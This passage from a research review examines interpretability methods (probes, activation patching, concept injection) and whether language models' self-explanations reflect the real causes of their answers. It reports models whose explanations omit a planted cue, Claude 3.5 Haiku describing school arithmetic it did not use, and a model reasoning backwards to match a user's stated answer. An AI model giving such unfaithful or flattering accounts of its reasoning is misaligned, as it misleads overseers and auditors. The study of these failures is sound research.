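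The gap between 27% and 6% arises partly because Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group for its influence on the output. When they ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, the figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The second result still supports their warning that a probe's weights don't identify the features a model uses, but it's much weaker evidence that the other features do nothing.

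Some directions pass this kind of test easily. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction to a small Qwen model's activations during English text made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. A direction can also pass in a way that refutes the original hypothesis. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a direction that distinguishes repeated from non-repeated words, at a point in training where a small model performs below chance. Removing random or scrambled-label directions changed almost nothing. Removing the real one made performance worse, so it mattered to the model's performance but can't have been the simple cause of the errors.

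### When patching creates the effect it measures

Patching can mislead when researchers copy only one direction of the activations, especially if they trained that direction to have a large effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network. It stores its input *x* in three units as (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

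With input 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in activations from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The sum of those two units has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch splits the increase evenly between them, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying only the third unit from the input 5 run would give the same output, even though this patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

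Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The patch was meant to make it favour "John" over the correct answer, "Mary", and a score of 100% means that it removed Mary's entire lead. Patching a trained direction in one layer scored 46.7%, while copying that entire layer scored −8%, meaning that it slightly increased the lead. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that has no route to the output, the score fell to 13.5%. They could also find a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

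They also give an example that passes. A trained direction in the residual stream scored 140.7%, and still scored 127.5% without the part that the relevant later components don't read. Copying the entire residual stream at that point scored 123.6%. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking their role by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They calculate that the tiny network's third unit, which really does carry the signal, would also fail the same test, because removing the unread part leaves only 20% of its effect. But the effect drops to 20% because removing that part shortens the direction used for patching. Rescaling the direction to full length restores the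 full effect. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, because in such a small network both directions reduce to the same line. The toy example therefore doesn't settle whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also note that the 46.7% direction flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component can matter without flipping answers, because several components usually share a signal.

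Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when copying a part can have more effect than copying the whole. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction *d* of length 1 is

*e*(*d*) = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations, and *w* is the gradient of the output. These effects, added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

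Suppose two activations have Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). Copying both has an effect of 1, but copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of about 1.21, and copying along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of about −0.21. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, copying both has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. The tiny network shows the same pattern. Training that rewards larger effects selects such directions, so a larger effect isn't better evidence in itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training towards a target effect instead. Compared with copying everything, even the example that passed is a little inflated, because its effect was 140.7% rather than 123.6%.

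### Does an explanation draw on the cause of the answer?

Eftekharizadeh applied such controls to a case where the cause of an answer was known. He ran 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence attributing a particular wrong answer to a domain expert. He then asked the model why it had chosen that answer.

| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations that credit the cue | R² for recovering the cue |
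|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | 0.94 |

The cue clearly caused many of the answers, and the explanations rarely mentioned it. When an explanation left out the cue, either the model may have made up a reason from the answer alone, or the cue may have influenced the explanation without being named in it. Eftekharizadeh used three internal tests to look for that influence.

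He started with attribution, a method for finding a few components that account for most of the cue's effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers. For the effect on the explanation, this ratio was 2.42 at first but 1.85 on separate questions, below the minimum of 2 he had set in advance. A few high scores alone don't show that those components carry the cue, because a model needs some components to write any fluent text.

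The next test copied activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This moved the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Activations from a run whose cue named a different option moved it by 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on the cue. It came from text positions that didn't line up. With a neutral sentence of the right length in the comparison, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022).

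### The scrambled-label control

In the last test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue named. This involved subtracting the activations under one cue from those under another for each question, then estimating the contribution of each option. On new questions, the estimates predicted at least 94% of the variation in these differences (R² ≥ 0.94) in all four models, so the cue was easy to read from the activations.

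To test whether the explanation depended on it, he erased the component along the direction *v* from the activations *h* at the point where the model gives its answer:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

In Llama 3.2 3B, this moved the prediction by 0.0028 on the same scale. It was the largest effect of any cue direction in the study, but only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. Random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations did not reproduce this effect in any of three runs, so a researcher using only that control would probably have reported a success.

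He then scrambled the option labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Erasing the new direction, an edit of similar size, reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. His rule required the upper end of the 95% interval for that share to be below 50%, so the original direction failed.

The scrambled direction may be a stricter control than it seems. It is a mixture of real activation differences, all produced by changing the cue, so it probably lies largely within the part of activation space where cues differ. Erasing it could therefore remove real information about other options. The failure is good evidence that the effect was not specific to the two options being compared, but weaker evidence that it was unrelated to the cue.

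In Qwen3 1.7B, erasing or replacing the direction had no measurable effect. In Qwen3 8B, replacing it moved the prediction about 0.01% as much as changing the cue did, which is too little to mean much.

### A partial pass

Eftekharizadeh later added Llama 3.2 1B under the same rules. Erasing its cue direction had no measurable effect, but replacing the component with its value under the other cue moved the prediction by 0.00047 (95% interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). The scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23% of this shift, so the model passed on that one measure. It passed in all three runs, but the runs differed only in their control directions, so they were not independent confirmations.

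The edits also differed in size. All the directions had length 1, but the activations differed more along the real direction, so replacing that component made an edit about three times as large as the scrambled control's. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled edit as large as the real one would have reproduced roughly half the effect, close to the 50% limit. The real edit was about twelve times as large as the edits along random directions.

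A second problem affects all four models. The question always asked why the model had chosen the option the original cue named, so switching cues changed both which option the expert supported and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. The pass could reflect sensitivity to that disagreement rather than to the named option.

### Why a failed test does not show absence

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the failed tests leave use of the cue "not established". Each test covered a few places and kinds of edit, so the explanation could still depend on the cue in other ways. For example, the cue sentence was still in the prompt when the model explained itself, so the model could have read it directly rather than through the single position where he edited the activations.

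The choice of layer may also have mattered. He used the layer where the cue was easiest to read (layer 2 or 3, close to the original words), but the model may use the cue at a different layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe could read one property of Chameleon 7B throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening on it had the largest effect at layer 5.

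Failed probes need the same caution. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe for a model's representation of what would have happened if it had chosen a different option. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. A follow-up showed that the probe's design made it insensitive to the labels it was supposed to distinguish, so its failure is not evidence that the model lacked this representation.

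The evidence that the cue caused the answers still holds, because it comes from running the questions with and without the cue. A researcher can therefore still mark an explanation as incomplete if it omits the cue, but she can't claim that the model wrote the explanation without using the cue.

### A checklist for internal measurements

1. Fix the site in advance. Choose the layer and position before seeing what any intervention does there. If you pick the best layer afterwards, give the control the same advantage, as *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) does by also taking the best layer for each set of shuffled labels.
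2. Use a matched null, a control that goes through the same procedure without the information you are testing for. For a fitted direction, scramble the labels and fit it again, in addition to trying random directions. For copied activations, use a source with a different cue.
3. Audit the edit sizes. Measure how much each intervention actually changed the activations, because directions of equal length can produce very unequal edits.
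4. Test once on held-out data. In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to finalise the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the held-out questions it was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

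## Comparing a model's explanation of its answer with the cause of the answer

Once an experimenter has measured what caused a model's answer, she can ask the model why it gave that answer and score how well its explanation matches the measured cause.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their prompts listed the correct answer first for every example question, and the models followed that pattern on new questions. The models' explanations systematically failed to mention the pattern. Eftekharizadeh's experiment with the expert's wrong answer has the same design.

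This kind of test checks only whether the explanation names one particular cause. An answer usually has several causes, so an explanation can leave out the cue and still be right about the causes it does name. The test also works only when the cue changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less often as models improve, which leaves fewer explanations to score.

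### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to find what inside Claude 3.5 Haiku causes its answer to 36 + 59. They found two parallel routes. One handles rough sizes, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other handles last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer.

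When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method that schools teach. They also traced the answer within that conversation and found the same features, so Haiku had not switched to the school method there. Haiku was not trained to misdescribe its arithmetic, unlike the Pando models that were trained to give false reasons. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

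Part of Haiku's explanation is right, since the trace does include a step that combines the 6 and the 9. They differ on the tens digit, which is calculated with an exact carry according to the explanation and with an estimate according to the trace. The trace is stronger evidence for the estimate than against the carry, because it describes a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The replacement takes Haiku's attention patterns (which control how information moves between words) as given, and puts whatever it fails to reproduce into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. A carry could be hidden in the attention patterns or the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses, and report getting satisfying insight from them for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

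"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests such hypotheses by changing the features in Haiku itself. In one test, Haiku predicted the year 1995 in an academic reference using the same "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature. Replacing it with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction to 1998, as expected if the feature's label is correct. This result supports only the last-digit route, where the trace and the explanation largely agree.

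Another example in the same paper is more convincing. A user asked Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. It presented 0.8 as the cosine and used it to reach 4, but the trace showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features involved moved the answer away from 0.8. Changing the user's number also consistently made the reasoning end at the new number, which anyone could check without internal access. Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find, so the example doesn't show how often models reason backwards like this.

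### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A handful of traced examples isn't enough to measure a success rate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured one by asking narrower questions whose answers they could find by running an intervention.

In the patching test, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a short list of countries. The experimenters replace its activations at one word and one block of layers with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record the resulting answer. An explainer model receives the text, the location and the copied activation, and has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes. In the hint test, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the model would answer without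 the hint.

The explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains, while the original stays fixed. This matters because training can also improve the match between description and behaviour by changing the behaviour. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this deliberately.

Exact match is the share of predictions that are entirely correct. Content match measures only whether the explainer names the right answer. Has-changed F1 measures only how well the explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and is the average of the F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged". An explainer that always predicts the same outcome has a has-changed F1 of about 33% if the two outcomes are equally common. The table shows the results for explaining Qwen3 8B, in percent.

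| Explainer | Patching: exact match | Patching: has-changed F1 | Patching: content match | Hint: exact match | Hint: has-changed F1 | Hint: content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained to explain | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

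The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the experimenters had built the test so that this happened in roughly half of them. Its low scores reflect wrong predictions rather than badly formatted replies, because the experimenters worded the prompts so that it nearly always used the right format. An auditor who asks an untrained model about a hint may therefore get a far less accurate account than the model could give after training.

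The patching scores call for more caution. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the copied activation, exact match fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. Most of what it learned must therefore come from the text and the location of the patch. For example, it could learn that patching the last word of a city's name often has an effect. Such patterns help predict patching results, but learning them isn't the same as reading an internal state. Training also took tens of thousands of examples, so someone first has to run the interventions that the explanations are supposed to replace.

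### Reporting planted preferences

When the experimenter plants the cause, she can choose one that common sense would never suggest. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and took the option *o* with the higher total:

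score(*o*) = *ω*₁*o*₁ + *ω*₂*o*₂ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅

Here *ω_i* is the weight on attribute *i*, and *o_i* is the option's rescaled value for that attribute. The models were trained on 50 choices per character and were never given the weights.

Each model then made 50 new choices per character. The researchers used logistic regression on these choices to estimate the weights the model was actually using. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations that did not include these choices, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

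Suppose these were the results for Macbeth:

| | Size | Ceiling height | Natural light | Quiet | Walkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight estimated from choices | 80 | −40 | 20 | −60 | 0 |
| Weight the model reports | 50 | 30 | 20 | −40 | −60 |

Both rows average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

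*r* = 5,600 / √(12,000 × 9,000) ≈ 0.54

This matches GPT-4o's score in the study, where the correlation covers all 500 weights at once. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50. Reports this accurate can still predict the wrong choice. Suppose one condo is larger by 0.3 and has higher ceilings by 0.7, on scales from 0 to 1, and the two are otherwise equal. The real weights give it a score of 80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.7 = −4 relative to the other, so Macbeth turns it down. The reported weights give it 50 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7 = 36, which wrongly predicts that Macbeth chooses it.

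As a control, the original models, without the planted weights, answered the same questions. Their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what people usually want in a condo.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models' choices did not follow the planted weights exactly, so even a perfect report of those weights would have scored only 0.84 or 0.87.

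Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This gain is harder to interpret because common sense does help with these preferences. The models may partly have learned to put sensible guesses on the right scale.

The researchers don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes retrieving a stored fact about oneself from monitoring a decision as it happens. A stored description may be just as useful to an auditor, but it could go out of date if later training changed the choices without changing the description.

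Anyone who could query the model could recover the planted weights from its choices, as the researchers did using 50 choices per character. Asking the model for the weights took only ten prompts per character but was less accurate.

### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

An explanation in the model's own words rarely has a single correct version to compare it with. Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The two patients come from real data and differ in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

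NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and plain accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For example, NSG was 35.6% for Qwen3 32B, whereas a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

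However, for about 6% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

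These are average results on yes-or-no questions, with language models as the readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design with human readers as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. None of the models had an incentive to hide its reasons, so the results provide little evidence about a model trained to conceal them.

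*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour in more open-ended conversations. Its automated investigator edits a prompt, samples new replies and measures whether the behaviour goes away. One model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

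The researchers trained models to predict, yes or no, whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including hints and prompts from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same transcripts. Training them to write explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

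### What an outside observer could have inferred

A model's explanation of its answer can be accurate even if the model has no privileged access to itself. Privileged access is the ability to report something about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not infer. If a model reports that a patient's age affected its diagnosis, another model could have guessed the same thing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to the way people notice hunger without having to watch what they do. Haiku's account of its addition shows no sign of privileged access, since any model trained on a school textbook could have written it.

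Papers use the term for claims of different strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the hypothesis as access to internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from behaviour. Li and colleagues use it for the hypothesis that a model trained to explain itself does so better than other models trained to explain it. The second hypothesis could be true without the first, because the other models may miss information that could be recovered from behaviour.

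The choice of outsider therefore matters, and the outsider must at least see the same text as the model. For example, a model can sometimes report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a finding by Song and colleagues that a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the output, so a correct report need not come from knowledge of an internal setting.

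If the model receives training, the outsider needs the same training. Binder and colleagues met this condition in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, and the first did better. Li and colleagues made the same comparison using hints. Qwen scored 83.4% when explaining itself, and Llama scored 58.1% when explaining Qwen. Qwen might simply be the better explainer, so they also had both models explain Llama, and Llama scored 63.8% to Qwen's 56.7%. Each model explained itself better than the other model did, though Llama's advantage was only about 7 percentage points.

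Another of their tests suggests that some of the advantage comes from using a compatible internal format, which a close relative of the model also has. The explainers described what various internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. Llama 3 8B is a different model, but its activations are very similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B.

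That can't explain the hint results, because the explainer there receives only text. When the explainer is a copy of Qwen, it may instead work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about Binder's experiment and call it a very limited kind of introspection, because it gives the model's answer but not the reasons for it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets such results as evidence that models predict themselves well, not that they are aware of their own processing. An auditor with query access doesn't need this ability, since she can delete the hint and run the question again.

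Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of swap with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no privileged access. A model trained on data about the other predicted it as well as the other predicted itself. They add that Binder and colleagues had found no advantage with hints either. One possible reason these results differ from Li and colleagues' hint results is that a dry run is much easier when the answer is one of four letters than when the question is whether a story would stay funny.

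Results for models without such training also conflict. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models generally estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in further tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, while an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record. The analyst may have scored higher because it was better at forecasting than some of the models, but that wouldn't explain why the models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

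Mayne and colleagues base their argument for privileged access on a different comparison. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG higher, depending on the family. This advantage was consistent but small. The predictors were wrong roughly 30% of the time without an explanation, so the advantage amounts to about one extra correct prediction in a hundred. The substitute explanations gave around nine tenths of the benefit of the originals.

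The substitute explanations also came from an outsider that had never studied the model. The outsider was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the model's. The comparison therefore shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but it does not show that an observer familiar with the model would have missed it. A stricter test would show the outsider a few hundred of the model's past answers before asking it to explain the model's next answer.

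## Testing self-reports by changing the model's internal state

To score a model's explanation of its answer, experimenters usually have to measure what caused the answer first. They can avoid this by adding something to the model's activations themselves and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic does this with a method he calls concept injection.

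### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is the sea. The experimenter sends the model "Tell me about the sea" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply begins. She does the same for many other words, averages the results, and subtracts:

*v* = *a*(sea) − average of *a*(other words)

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves a direction for the sea. She then opens a new conversation and tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. From just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply, she changes the activations *h* at the chosen layer to

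*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *α* is the strength of the injection. The experimenter asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On control trials, she sends the same text with *α* set to zero.

The text is identical in both cases, so the model can't infer the answer from it. The experimenter knows that the right answer to her first question is "yes" when *α* is above zero and "no" otherwise. She is less sure of the right answer to the second, because the direction may represent more than "the sea".

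### Why naming the concept is weak evidence

Adding the sea direction makes a model more likely to write about the sea, whatever the question. If its reply begins "I am thinking about", the injection may supply the next word, and the model will seem to have reported a thought.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the experimenters injected "lightning" into two models and wrote the start of the reply themselves: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about the word". Both models ranked "lightning" as the most likely next word. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. But neither model could answer "no", so the result doesn't show that either would have detected the injection unaided.

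A "yes" is better evidence because a direction for the sea has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before it writes the concept word, and then names the concept correctly in a coherent reply. The order matters because a model that has already written about waves could infer the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then changed its answer.

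### Detection rates in Claude models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 random words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% at 95% confidence.

Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. With weaker injections, the model usually reported nothing. With stronger ones, it wrote nonsense or responded mainly about the concept, for example by describing a speck of dust as if it could see it. At moderate strengths, it sometimes denied detecting a thought in words that seemed to reflect the injected concept: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The 20% success rate comes from the best setting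 in a search, so a setting fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also say "yes" because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as the sea. He therefore told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

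The first of these controls gives a very different result in a small model. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain asked Llama 3.1 8B about injected thoughts and about facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection increased the likelihood of "yes" as much on the factual questions as on the question about thoughts. A detection rate for this model would therefore measure only its tendency to say "yes".

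### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that lead Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection. At their main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections and raised no false alarms. They analysed the model with transcoders, networks that imitate part of a model using features that are easier to interpret.

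Macar and colleagues found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Other features, which they call "evidence carriers", sit in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to particular directions and suppresses the gates. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model answers "yes". When the researchers reset the top gate features to their values from a run without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a clean one made the model falsely report a thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

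Returning the gates to normal had much less effect on naming. When the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. Detection and naming therefore seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the model detects some concepts only because their directions point towards "yes". If that were the whole explanation, reversing such a direction should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of well-detected concepts, subtracted one direction from the other, and injected the difference and its reverse in separate trials. Both produced a detection in 23.3% of pairs.

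The ability to detect an injected thought depends on training. Gemma's base model, which has had no chat training, claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of clean trials and about as often after an injection. OLMo could tell injected trials from clean ones only after preference training with DPO. Some of this training may also suppress correct reports. At a lower strength, removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. If 10 of 1,000 conversations contained an injection, the modified model would correctly flag about 6 and wrongly flag about 72.

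### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its 30 to 50 control trials. However, the rate of correctly naming the injected concept did not exceed 14% at any layer.

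They argue that these models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that when a model names the right concept, it is because the injection keeps pushing it towards that word. If the model could partly identify the concept, a wrong guess for "sea" should be something like "lake". But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

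Three further experiments separate detection from naming:

- The researchers put the concept word into the conversation before the trial. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- They measured when guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. This fits a model that says "apple" unless the injection has had time to win out.

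The "apple" answers are good evidence about the failures, but they show little about the successes, which could still come from reading the content. Stopping the injection tests the successes better, but the result was mixed. For injections at layers 20 to 40, Qwen mentioned the concept about as often whether or not the injection continued. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injection can have lasting effects on the output without the model recognising it. This is plausible, but hard to distinguish from a weak ability to read the concept. I am therefore more confident that detection doesn't require knowing the content than that models never read it.

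Their controls also show that the raw detection rates overstate real detection. At many layers, models with an injected thought were as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that they had themselves. Even at a setting where this problem was small, in 29% of trials Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the detection is real.

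### An unusual state or an altered one?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that a model may detect injections accurately but question what it is detecting. In the standard experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from a correct "yes" which one the model is reporting.

They therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and filled the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. When the only options were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B labeled 48.5% of these prompts as injections, compared with 10.9% of real injections and none of the trials with no intervention. They then let models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B labeled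 real injections "injected" 40.2% of the time and "manipulated prompt" 37.6% of the time.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which concept injection meets because the text contains no clue about the injection. The second is that the model must represent something about its own processing. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size might detect injections very accurately, but it would fail the second condition because it only reacts to size and doesn't represent its own state as a state.

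They also found that some other tests fail the first condition. In one, researchers compute a label from the model's activations on each sentence, give the model labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Classifiers given only the representations of the input words did as well as the model. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model was only slightly more accurate than if it had always given the most common label.

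The two-option test seems slightly unfair to Gemma. A prompt that orders the model to think constantly about the sea has, in a sense, put a thought there, and the test offered no better answer. The three-option test fixes this, but in 55.0% of the trials with an obsessive prompt, Llama 70B answered that nothing had happened, even though the instructions were in its prompt. This may mean that Llama is bad at the task, which would make its confusion weaker evidence for a general anomaly detector.

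Singh and colleagues also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 could often copy a sentence exactly and also name an unrelated concept injected over it, so the injection did not simply replace the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) similarly separates the input from the injected concept in models that process images. The model must name the object it sees, say whether there was an injection, and name the injected concept in a separate field. Correctly naming the injected concept doesn't count as clean introspection if the model also claims to see it in the image.

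Even if a model passed the three-option test, Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that it uses the signal, for example to express less confidence, and that the signal depends on the intervention itself rather than on a side effect such as larger activations.

### Asking where the change was

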